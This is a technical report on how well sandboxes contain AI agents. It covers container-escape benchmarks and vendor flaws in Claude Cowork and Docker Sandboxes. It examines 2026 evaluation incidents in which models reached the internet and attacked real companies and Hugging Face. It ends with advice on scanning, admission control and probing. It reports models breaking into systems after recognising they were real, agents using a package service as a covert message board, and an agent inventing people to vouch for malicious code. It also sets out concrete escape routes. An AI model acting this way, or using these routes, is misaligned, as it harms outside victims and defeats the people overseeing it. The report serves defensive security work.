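| 4–5 | Five known flaws in Kubernetes software, a container runtime or the kernel | None |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best in this round, each succeeding in about half of its attempts overall. The first row of the table is an inference from those rates. Smaller models did worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeding in 18% of its attempts. Many attempts cost around a dollar, so an attacker could afford to repeat them.

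In a further test, the researchers told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 what the weakness was. Opus's success on hard tasks roughly doubled, while GPT-5's barely changed. Finding the weakness had apparently been a large part of the difficulty for Opus. An agent running in a popular open-source sandbox may already have such a hint, because the sandbox's default settings are public.

The results became outdated within about two months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. It could use 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original limit, so some of the improvement may come from the higher limit. The sandbox had crashed in all 14 failed attempts. If the model made all 90 planned attempts, it succeeded in about 84% of them.

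Every task contained a weakness that the researchers knew could be exploited, so the results, like the difficulty ratings, don't show how often operators leave such weaknesses or how a model would perform against a patched, well-configured container. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that the first tests found no new flaws. The models had instructions to escape and nobody was monitoring for intrusions, so the success rates also can't be used to predict how often an agent would try to escape during ordinary work or whether it would be caught.

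The openings the researchers left by accident, such as the default Vagrant logins on their own test machines, are in some ways more informative than the deliberate ones. The researchers found four of them by reading records of the models' successful attempts. Although the team specialised in container escapes, it had overlooked a well-known default password, which the models tried without a hint.

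### Claude Cowork and the files behind the virtual machine

The local Mac version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran inside a Linux virtual machine. In July 2026, the company Accomplish AI reported that the agent could still read files across the Mac, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*.

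The virtual machine had write access to the Mac's file system through a shared folder. Techzine explains that the agent used a Linux kernel flaw, CVE-2026-46331, to become root inside the virtual machine. As root, it could use the shared folder to reach the Mac's files. One short instruction was enough to make the agent carry out the whole attack.

Neither account describes a flaw in the hypervisor. The attack left the virtual machine through the shared folder, and apparently only the limits on ordinary accounts inside the machine had kept the agent from doing the same. The attack was at least an isolation failure, and it may have been close to an escape, since a program that can change a user's files can often get the user's computer to run its code.

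TechRadar calls the kernel flaw a zero-day, but Techzine reports that a patch came out in mid-June, before the disclosure. An updated kernel would have blocked this attack, although another flaw of the same kind could have made it possible again. Sharing only the folder the user had chosen would have protected the other files even if the agent became root.

Anthropic classified the report as "informative" and released no specific patch, according to Techzine. The latest version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default, which removes the direct share. Anthropic says that a proxy outside the cloud sandbox allows connections only to approved destinations and that credentials inside the sandbox expire within hours. If the agent needs a file from the user's computer, it requests the file through Anthropic's desktop app, so that app needs protection as a route into the computer.

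Anthropic also rejected an earlier report from the security company Armadin, which showed how to run commands as root inside Cowork's sandbox on Windows and remove its network restrictions. Anthropic objected that the attacker must already be able to run code on the host, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). Such an attacker starts outside the sandbox, so the attack is much less relevant to an agent trying to get out.

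### Docker Sandboxes and its credential proxy

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs. According to DZone, each sandbox has its own kernel, Docker engine and network, and has access to one project folder on the host. The keys for online services stay outside the sandbox, and a proxy on the host adds the right key to each request the agent makes.

A flaw in the product, CVE-2026-136998, could still let the proxy send keys to destinations the user hadn't approved. Users approve a key's network destinations when they set up an agent kit, a package of settings that may come from another company. If somebody later changed the kit, the proxy could send the key to a new destination without new approval, according to PCQuest.

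The flaw affected 13 services that shared the same code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, demonstrated it with a test key. Docker fixed it on 30 November 2026 in version 0.55.0, which enforces the approved destinations. Widespread attacks have not been confirmed. PCQuest advises users to replace any keys that may have been exposed.

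stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists 12 other flaws published between June and mid-November 2026. Most involve the connections between the sandbox and the outside.

| What the flaw affected | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files and folders | 4 | A sandbox could read or change files outside the shared folder on a Mac |
| Network limits | 3 | A sandbox could send data out through name lookups |
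| Credentials | 2 | A login token could reach the sandbox unmasked |
| Sockets | 1 | The host could connect a sandbox to a socket outside the shared folder |
| Other host software | 2 | Unpacking a malicious archive could overwrite files |

None of the 12 descriptions involves a break in the sandbox's separate kernel. The most serious flaw was in the host program that serves shared folders, and it might let a sandbox run code on the host.

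Some of the flaws made sound settings ineffective, so they were software flaws rather than misconfigurations. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) describes how code in a sandbox could write to a host folder that the operator had attached as read-only. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) explains that the list of approved destinations covered web traffic but not name lookups, the requests that turn a website's name into a network address. A program could therefore hide data in the names it looked up.

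Other suppliers have made similar mistakes with credentials. In April 2026 Daytona (2026), which provides sandboxes for AI agents, disclosed that requests could carry a user's login credential into the sandbox. Anyone who stole it could use the permissions of the account that had launched the sandbox, including access to the organisation's other sandboxes. Daytona fixed the problem within five hours by making its proxy remove the credential before requests reached the sandbox.

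The count of twelve flaws in one product in less than six months partly reflects Docker's policy of treating code inside the sandbox as untrusted and publishing CVE records when that code gets around a documented limit. Other vendors classify comparable reports as informational or expected behaviour. Comparing CVE counts could therefore make a vendor that records its sandbox failures look less safe than one that doesn't.

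## Isolation failures during AI evaluations

Before releasing an AI model, developers test how well it can break into computers. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model attacks a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Developers often switch off the filters that normally block hacking so that they can measure what the model can do. The sandbox then has to contain a capable model that has been instructed to attack. During several of these exercises in 2026, models attacked real organisations outside the practice system.

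### The reachable Docker engine of 2024

OpenAI's *o1 system card*, a 2024 safety report, describes an early case. A version of the o1-preview model without its final safety training had to attack a program in a container to obtain a hidden string, called a flag, but a bug in the test system kept the container from starting. The model scanned the network and found the Docker engine's management interface on the virtual machine that hosted the tests. It used the interface to start a new copy of the broken container, and this copy printed the flag.

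OpenAI calls the reachable interface a misconfiguration. The model could probably have used its access to the engine to escape, but it only read the flag. OpenAI says it didn't rely on Docker or the virtual machine for security, and that its systems remained secure. But the exercise relied on the container to hide the flag, so this was still a small isolation failure. OpenAI doesn't say how long the interface had been reachable.

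### The cases disclosed in 2026

Four of the six cases below involve Irregular, an outside company that runs security tests for AI developers.

| Case | Isolation intended | Isolation in place | Opening | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | No internet access | Open internet access | Misconfiguration | About three months |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | No internet access | Open internet access | Misconfiguration | Not published |
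| Meta's model at Irregular | No internet access | Open internet access | Misconfiguration | Not published |
| Google's model at Irregular | Apparently no internet access | Open internet access | Probably the same misconfiguration | From May until July at the latest |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Software packages only, through an internal service | As intended, until agents exploited the service | Zero-day | 11 days, after warnings since May |
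| AISI's test | Separation from AISI's other systems, with internet access | As intended | None | Up to three days |

### Anthropic's models at Irregular

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents, which involved six runs:

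- In four runs, the model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the system was real but continued.
- In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it before PyPI removed it about an hour later.
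- In one run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but Irregular's machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the misconfiguration. It was also a misconfiguration by this report's definition, and the models didn't need to break out of anything to reach the internet.

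The victims' systems also had ordinary weaknesses, such as weak passwords and services that required no login. One of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package was a security company's malware scanner. Although the scanner routinely ran suspicious software, it had company credentials where that software could reach them. The package stole the credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into the company's systems.

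The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic found the first signs of them on 23 July. By the end of July it had contacted two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In early April it had begun a company-wide security effort, which included blocking outgoing traffic from its own computing clusters by default, but it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

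In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). In August it said that they were both, and that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The revised explanation affects how much blame the models deserve for the break-ins, but it doesn't change how the models got internet access.

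### What six runs in 141,006 measures

Six of the 141,006 reviewed runs, or about 1 in 23,500, led to a break-in. Isolation may have been missing in more runs, because a run in which the model had internet access but solved the exercise without using it would not count among the six.

Anthropic describes the 141,006 runs as ones in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", but doesn't publish how many had a working connection. If all of them did, isolation was missing every time, and about one run in 23,500 led to a break-in. If only a tenth did, about one in 2,350 of those connected runs led to a break-in. The low rate of break-ins is therefore no evidence that the sandboxes were usually closed.

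The rate also depends heavily on the exercises. Four of the six runs came from the one exercise whose fictional target shared its name with a real website. With the same open connection, a different set of exercises could have produced far more break-ins, or none.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google at Irregular

Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case on 29 July. According to OpenAI (2026), a model that had been told it had no internet access attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. The model apparently exploited a basic flaw, then found and used credentials for running the site. OpenAI says the model had internet access because of a misconfiguration and didn't use a zero-day.

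According to Reuters (2026), Meta confirmed its case on 5 August and also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model changed the victim's internal systems. Meta has said little else. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, calls the company's statement brief and vague.

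Google's case happened in May but was the last to become public. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks such incidents, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test at Irregular. The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public code repository in the other two. Google learned of the break-ins in July but confirmed them only in September, after the newspaper contacted it. Google said the break-ins didn't warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real.

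These four cases are weak evidence about how often AI developers misconfigure their sandboxes, because one mistake may explain most or all of them. OpenAI says Irregular told it about related incidents at other developers "from the same testing environment". The cases do show that a single contractor's mistake can affect several competing companies at once.

The total number of incidents is also unknown. Irregular published findings in August but didn't disclose how many had occurred, according to The Record, a security news site. Irregular also defended internet access as necessary to fully test a model's hacking skills, Johnson (2026) reports in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. That may be true of some tests, but the models in these cases had been told they had no internet access.

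### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's test environment. OpenAI ran its security tests in containers without direct internet access. The agents sometimes needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, an internal service that fetches packages from the internet and stores copies. Agents in many separate tests shared login details for it.

In July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws, and guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the company's production systems, ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

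OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the danger:

- **12 May:** An agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began using the service as a message board.
- **26 May:** Agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** Responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run. They advised that the run didn't need to stop.
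- **5 July:** Artifactory had crashed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the route they had used.
- **7 July:** The security tests resumed.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an intrusion. OpenAI stopped the tests on 19 July, after an alert about activity in its own network, and connected them with the intrusion the next day. The agents had internet access for 11 days before that alert. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the message board.

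Impossible tasks seem to have encouraged the agents to look for other routes, as the broken container had encouraged o1-preview to do. In OpenAI's tests, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board.

On 9 July, a day after other agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, an agent escaped its sandbox and became root on the virtual machine that ran it. OpenAI doesn't explain how the agent did this. OpenAI's network controls still blocked the agent from connecting to the internet directly, so it went through Artifactory too.

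### The causes of the later stages

The agents got out through a zero-day in Artifactory, but they needed other weaknesses to get further. The table classifies the main stages of the attack at Hugging Face and a separate attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July.

| What the agents did | Cause |
|---|---|
| Used Hugging Face accounts whose keys were publicly available | Exposed credentials |
| Ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers | Software flaws, probably zero-days |
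| Took control of a host from one of those servers | Excess permissions, including access to a privileged container |
| Collected keys to clusters, code repositories and the company's private network | Exposed credentials and excess permissions |
| Started a privileged pod in another cluster | Excess permissions |
| Escaped from an Artifactory container at OpenAI | Known vulnerability in the Linux kernel |
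| Took administrator control of an OpenAI cluster and read 956 stored secrets | Exposed credentials and excess permissions |

Under the five-cause scheme, excess permissions are misconfigurations if the program didn't need them. OpenAI doesn't establish that for every stage, and it doesn't say whether an update for the kernel flaw was available. If no update was available, the kernel stage fits better with the zero-days.

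The two host takeovers in the table show that the same agents could escape with or without a software flaw. At Hugging Face, they went through a privileged pod, as in the UNC4899 attack. The OpenAI takeover is a rare confirmed case of a container escape through a kernel flaw outside a planned escape test. The agents adapted an already public exploit to the machine.

Narrower permissions blocked one route to stored secrets. In 2024, Wiz's researchers obtained a Hugging Face machine's identity from the metadata service and used it to read stored secrets. In 2026, an agent obtained temporary credentials for a machine in the same way, but those credentials let it read only information about that machine and its own pod, and Hugging Face's cluster denied its requests for secrets. Other agents got the secrets with a different token that had more permissions. In under 13 hours, the agents went from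 running code in one pod to controlling hosts and holding administrator access across several clusters.

### A new exploit or a permissive design

News reports mostly treat the Hugging Face case as the opposite of the Irregular cases. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts configuration errors with an agent's use of an unknown vulnerability. The Record calls OpenAI's case "a genuine sandbox escape". On this reading, the sandbox failed because the agents found a vulnerability its operator couldn't have known about.

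The other reading attributes the failure more to the design. OpenAI let untrusted code use a service that could itself connect to the internet, so a single flaw in that service was enough to remove the network restriction. Hugging Face, as quoted by Willison, describes the package proxy as one of the sandbox's main permitted routes to the internet. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* draws a general lesson: "Limited network access quickly becomes full Internet access". OpenAI now accepts part of this argument, saying that blocking direct internet access was insufficient when agents could attack shared services that had other routes to the internet.

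A package service is still a reasonable precaution because it gives agents the software they need without letting them contact any website they choose. The direct connections that OpenAI blocked apparently stayed blocked. The term "misconfiguration" also doesn't quite fit the service, because OpenAI's policy allowed agents to use it. They needed a software flaw to reach the rest of the internet through it, which the policy didn't allow.

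The service's history makes the first reading less convincing by July. Agents had reached the internet through Artifactory in May and taken control of Artifactory in June. OpenAI fixed the flaw it knew about and put the service back into use, but agents found another within about a day of the tests resuming. Willison notes that Artifactory's maker later credited OpenAI staff with reporting eight flaws. The flaw used on 8 July was unknown, but OpenAI had good reason to expect more flaws.

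Both a zero-day and the design of the package service contributed to the failure. The agents used the zero-day to take control of the service, and its internet connection gave them a way out. If the service had no internet connection and held only packages that OpenAI had copied in beforehand, the same flaw might have given the agents control of the service without letting them out. However, that design would have prevented agents from installing any package that nobody had anticipated.

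The disclosed cases amount to roughly one misconfigured environment and one exploited service, too few to show which cause is more common. Anthropic's later search of its internal evaluations offers a better comparison. Anthropic found several misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox. It found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. However, Anthropic gives no counts, and automated monitors could have missed a subtle exploit.

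### Deliberate internet access at AISI

On 4 August, AISI disclosed a case in which the sandbox worked as intended. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a test in which agents attacked simulated networks. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but the agents had internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations or otherwise outside the test's limits. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to vouch for the change, which a maintainer refused. The actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed them on 28 July because of unusual data leaving a test machine, and stopped the runs within about an hour.

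The agents broke a rule about which systems they could attack, but this wasn't an isolation failure by the definition used here, because AISI hadn't meant the virtual machines to keep them off the internet. AISI also says no agent tried to break out of its sandbox. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the permitted networks and some forbidden systems but didn't cover how the agents could use the open internet.

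This was arguably a misconfiguration, because the network settings gave the agents more access than the task required. They needed to download tools, not to create accounts and send messages. AISI had considered the risk and accepted it, but now says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. An audit comparing the network settings with AISI's policy would have found no discrepancy, because the policy allowed too much. Willison was surprised that AISI hadn't restricted the network at all and thought the result predictable.

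AISI reports a misconfiguration in the task rather than the sandbox. In some runs, errors in the task instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond the intended limits. The faulty instructions may have encouraged the attacks, but agents also went beyond the limits in some runs with correct instructions.

Open internet access also weakened the separation between runs. One agent left accounts and public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public view. OpenAI's agents had communicated similarly through Artifactory, although each ran in its own container. In both cases, the agents could all read from and write to a shared service, so separate sandboxes didn't keep them from working together.

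## Testing whether isolation holds

The operator of the Python service can use a Kubernetes network policy to deny its containers internet access. The policy works only if the cluster's network software enforces it. If the software doesn't, Kubernetes still accepts the policy, but a stranger's script can connect to any website. To verify the restriction, somebody has to try to connect from inside a container.

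Product comparisons also tend to rely on declarations. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder describes the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which rates seven layers of a sandbox. Strength scores run from 0 (no enforcement) to 4 (the resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox). The taxonomy includes a program that tests live sandboxes, but nearly all the scores for its 26 products come from documentation instead of tests.

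Operators can check isolation by scanning configuration files, by refusing unsafe workloads as they start, or by probing from inside a running sandbox.

### Scanning configuration files

A configuration scanner checks a file against a list of rules without running the program. A typical rule checks whether a setting is present and sometimes what its value is, as Minna, Massacci and Tuma (2024) explain in *Analyzing and Mitigating (with LLMs) the Security Misconfigurations of Helm Charts*. A scanner can therefore catch privileged mode or a shared Docker socket before the workload runs. It can't detect manual changes to the running system or tell whether a network policy is enforced.

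In *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners*, Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues (2026) tested ten scanners on 79 security recommendations. They wrote 241 otherwise secure manifests, each breaking one recommendation in one way. A scanner got credit for a recommendation if it caught at least one of the manifests that broke it.

| Scanner | Rules | Recommendations covered | Pod security, out of 33 | Access permissions, out of 26 |
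|---|---|---|---|---|
| KICS | 142 | 54.4% | 22 | 12 |
| Trivy | 169 | 53.2% | 25 | 10 |
| Polaris | 44 | 51.9% | 23 | 7 |
| Kubescape | 262 | 43.0% | 20 | 3 |
| Kubesec | 22 | 24.1% | 15 | 2 |

The other five scanners covered between 25% and 38%. None of the ten detected when a namespace lacked a Pod Security level, an omission that lets privileged pods start.

Running several scanners improves coverage but still leaves gaps. Together, the nine that rate severity rated 61 of the 79 recommendations, so a team using all nine could still miss up to 18. Only one problem received a rating from all nine. The ratings also differed widely. For 20 problems, the highest and lowest were at least 5 points apart on a 10-point scale. For example, one scanner rated a writable container file system as critical, while another rated it as information only.

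False alarms varied just as much. The study doesn't list each scanner's precision (the share of alerts that are correct), but its other scores imply that KICS and Trivy raised almost no false alarms, while nearly half of Kubescape's alerts were false. An alert counted as false if it pointed to the wrong line. Real files are messier than these manifests, so scanners may do worse in practice.

Choosing a scanner for build workflows is harder, because the one with more accurate alerts may miss more weaknesses. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) found that 57% of alerts from the scanner poutine were correct, but it caught only 11% of the weaknesses. Another scanner, zizmor, caught 59%, but only 23% of its alerts were correct. A team that uses zizmor has to dismiss about three false alarms for each real weakness it finds.

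A clean report can also mean that the scanner failed to read the file. *Compared to What?* (2026) warns that scanner output "degrades silently" in such cases. The study ran three scanners on 1,196 configuration files and kept a separate record to confirm that each scanner had processed every file.

### Refusing unsafe workloads

Admission control checks each request to create or change something in a Kubernetes cluster and rejects those that break a policy. Unlike a scan that developers can skip, it applies to every manifest sent to the cluster, including one an intruder submits with a stolen token. Some admission controllers can correct a request instead of rejecting it, according to *Implementation of New Security Features in CMSWEB Kubernetes Cluster at CERN* (2024).

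A new admission policy doesn't stop pods that are already running, but Gatekeeper, the tool described in the CERN paper, has a separate audit function that can find them. Admission control also misses containers started directly through a machine's Docker engine, because those requests never reach the Kubernetes API server. A policy can also check the wrong thing. SAP's cluster rejected pods running as root but accepted the user ID that bypassed its network rules.

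Operators need to check the controller itself. *Kube-Policies*, by the payments company Square, says the company's operators needed to know whether the controller was running, how many requests it denied, and why. CNCF's *Good apps aren't born, they're guided* (2026) warns that there may be no central record of rejections. Without one, an operator may not notice that a policy has stopped working.

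There seem to be no published figures comparing break-ins before and after admission control was introduced. The closest evidence comes from *KubeFence*, which describes a filter that lets an application request only the Kubernetes features it needs. The filter reduced the attack surface by an average of 35% compared with Kubernetes' ordinary access rules. That figure measures what an attacker could request, and attackers may never have used most of the features the filter blocked.

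### Probing from inside

A probe runs where the untrusted code will run and tries to do what the policy forbids.

| Target | What the probe tries | Sign of an opening |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | To contact a test server that the operator owns, both directly and through name lookups | The server records the contact |
| Metadata service | To get the machine's credentials | The service returns them |
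| Control interfaces | To contact the Docker engine, the kubelet and the Kubernetes API server | One of them accepts a forbidden request |
| Host files | To read a harmless marker file on the host and write to folders shared as read-only | The read or write succeeds |

A failed connection proves little if the test server was down, so the operator should first run the internet probe from a machine that has access. The test sandbox must also be an exact copy of the one in use, with the same role, network and shared folders.

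AISI compared probing with code review on a test copy of its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that AI models reviewing the source code produced the most "high" and "critical" warnings, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Code review was the easiest method to start, but it took the most staff time because the most experienced engineers had to spend so long sorting the warnings.

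AISI also gave models the access of an ordinary researcher and told them to reach data that a researcher shouldn't see. One model found a misconfiguration in how the platform separated its users and combined five steps to reach other users' work. That discovery cost less than £150 in model use. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the misconfiguration. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the models' activity, though a more advanced one flagged some.

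A fixed list of probes finds only the openings its author thought of. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, an agent inferred an employee's full name from a username in its container's network settings. It also made one permitted request that returned the names of more than a thousand models, and used them to work out a history of AISI's research. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. Testing with an inventive agent still can't prove that a sandbox has no unknown flaws.

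### How long an opening stays undetected

Suppose a team checks its sandbox every T days, each check finds every opening, and an opening is equally likely to appear at any moment between checks. An opening then lasts T/2 days on average, because its duration ranges from almost zero, if it appears just before a check, to almost T days, if it appears just after one.

With a check every 30 days, an opening goes unnoticed for 15 days on average and 30 at most. If the Python service runs 100 scripts a day, it runs about 1,500 in those 15 days.

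If the service instead runs a probe before each script, and the scripts run one at a time at even intervals, the checks are 14.4 minutes apart and the average delay is 7.2 minutes. More importantly, the probe catches any opening left over from an earlier run before the next script starts, so only an opening that appears during a run can expose the host to that script. This protection is weaker for long runs. In a ten-hour agent test, an opening that appears at a random moment lasts five hours on average before the run ends, so the team should also probe during the run.

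If each monthly check has an independent 50% chance of finding an opening, the average delay before detection is 45 days, compared with 15 days if every check finds it. But a scanner with no rule for a problem will miss it however often the team runs it.

The misconfiguration that gave Anthropic's models internet access at Irregular went unnoticed for about three months. A monthly internet probe would have found it within 30 days. If the connection was open from the start, a probe before the first run would have found it.

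### Permitted services extend the sandbox's reach

At OpenAI, agents got out through an approved package service while direct connections stayed blocked, so a test for direct internet access would not have exposed the weakness. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) draws the general rule that if code in a sandbox can take over a service, it may be able to reach whatever that service can reach. The operator should therefore list each permitted service, what it can connect to, which credentials it holds, and who else can read what the sandbox writes to it.

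GitLab recommends four precautions:

- Block the parts of the service that the sandbox doesn't need, such as its administration functions.
- Let a package service connect only to the package libraries it copies from.
- Watch for unusual traffic, such as long connections or large uploads.
- Secure the service as if it were open to the internet.

The second precaution would probably have helped OpenAI most. OpenAI had already blocked the exploited functions and removed the shared login from new tests, but neither step protected against the next flaw. That flaw would have given agents much less access if the service could have contacted only a few package libraries. Some libraries accept uploads, so the connection should also allow only downloads.

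A probe can also test this by having each permitted service try to fetch a page from the operator's test server. If the page arrives, the sandbox has internet access through that service.

### Changes announced in August 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each described changes after the incidents in their tests. Some were already in place and others were still under way.

| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
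| Host | High-risk or untrusted model code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines | High-risk internal hacking tests moved to "more robust isolation" |
| Network | Separate limits at the sandbox and the cluster, and no internet access through other services for high-risk work | No internet access by default, and a connection only to the model's own interface, with its keys kept outside |
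| Verification | Regular attacks by OpenAI's own models, plus automated probes | A check before every evaluation, and supervised escape attempts before testing begins |
| Response | Staff should pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes | A monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person |

In Anthropic's escape attempts, the model first reviews the configuration, then tries to get out. The attempts should take place without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each exercise is solvable and to tell models "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second wording makes a claim about the sandbox that was false in the Irregular tests.

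OpenAI argues that a team can't establish security once and rely on it, because several unrelated changes can combine to create an opening. It says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but that claim comes from a review after the event. An alert alone might not have prevented the break-in, since responders let the tests continue after an alert in June.

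AISI had released tools for building such sandboxes a year earlier. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes these tools, which are add-ons to Inspect, AISI's free software for testing AI models. The tools run an agent's commands in Docker containers, on Kubernetes or, for high-risk tests, in virtual machines managed by Proxmox. Inspect and the model stay outside the sandbox and send commands in. AISI helped the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisations METR and Apollo Research adopt the tools.

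The accompanying guidance rates isolation separately for the agent's tools, the host and the network, because a single overall rating could hide a weakness. AISI's own tests in July 2026, for example, combined a strong virtual machine with open internet access.

### What a small team should do first

A small team may not have time to correct its settings, remove credentials, close egress and add a virtual machine all at once.

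It makes sense to start with settings, credentials and egress because intruders often use these openings, and a virtual machine doesn't close many of them. At OpenAI, an agent became root on its virtual machine, but network controls still blocked its direct access to the internet. Pasquini and colleagues audited sandboxed agent tools and found that most still gave an attacker some access to the host.

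The reason to start with a virtual machine is that it protects the physical machine even when the team has missed a setting. The best scanner covered only about half of the recommendations, and settings change over time. Correcting the settings also cannot remove an unknown kernel flaw. If the virtual machine has no shared folders or powerful credentials, an intruder who takes over a privileged container inside it gains control of only that virtual machine.

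| Cause | What remains after fixing settings, credentials and egress | What remains after adding a virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | Mistakes the team hasn't found | Network routes and folders shared from the physical machine |
| Insecure default | Defaults the team doesn't know about | Defaults that expose credentials or network services |
| Exposed credential | Keys the program still needs | All of them |
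| Known vulnerability | Flaws in the shared kernel and permitted services | Flaws in the hypervisor and permitted services |
| Zero-day | The same, with no update to install | The same, with no update to install |

For the Python service, the team should first remove the cloud key, block egress and turn off privileged mode, because these changes take little work and a virtual machine can't replace the first two. It should add the virtual machine before it accepts scripts from strangers, since every script can attack the shared kernel. If the scripts already run without keys or network access, the team could add the virtual machine first, because the kernel is then the main remaining target. The order also matters less if the team's cloud provider makes microVMs easy to use, since the team could then do both in the same week.
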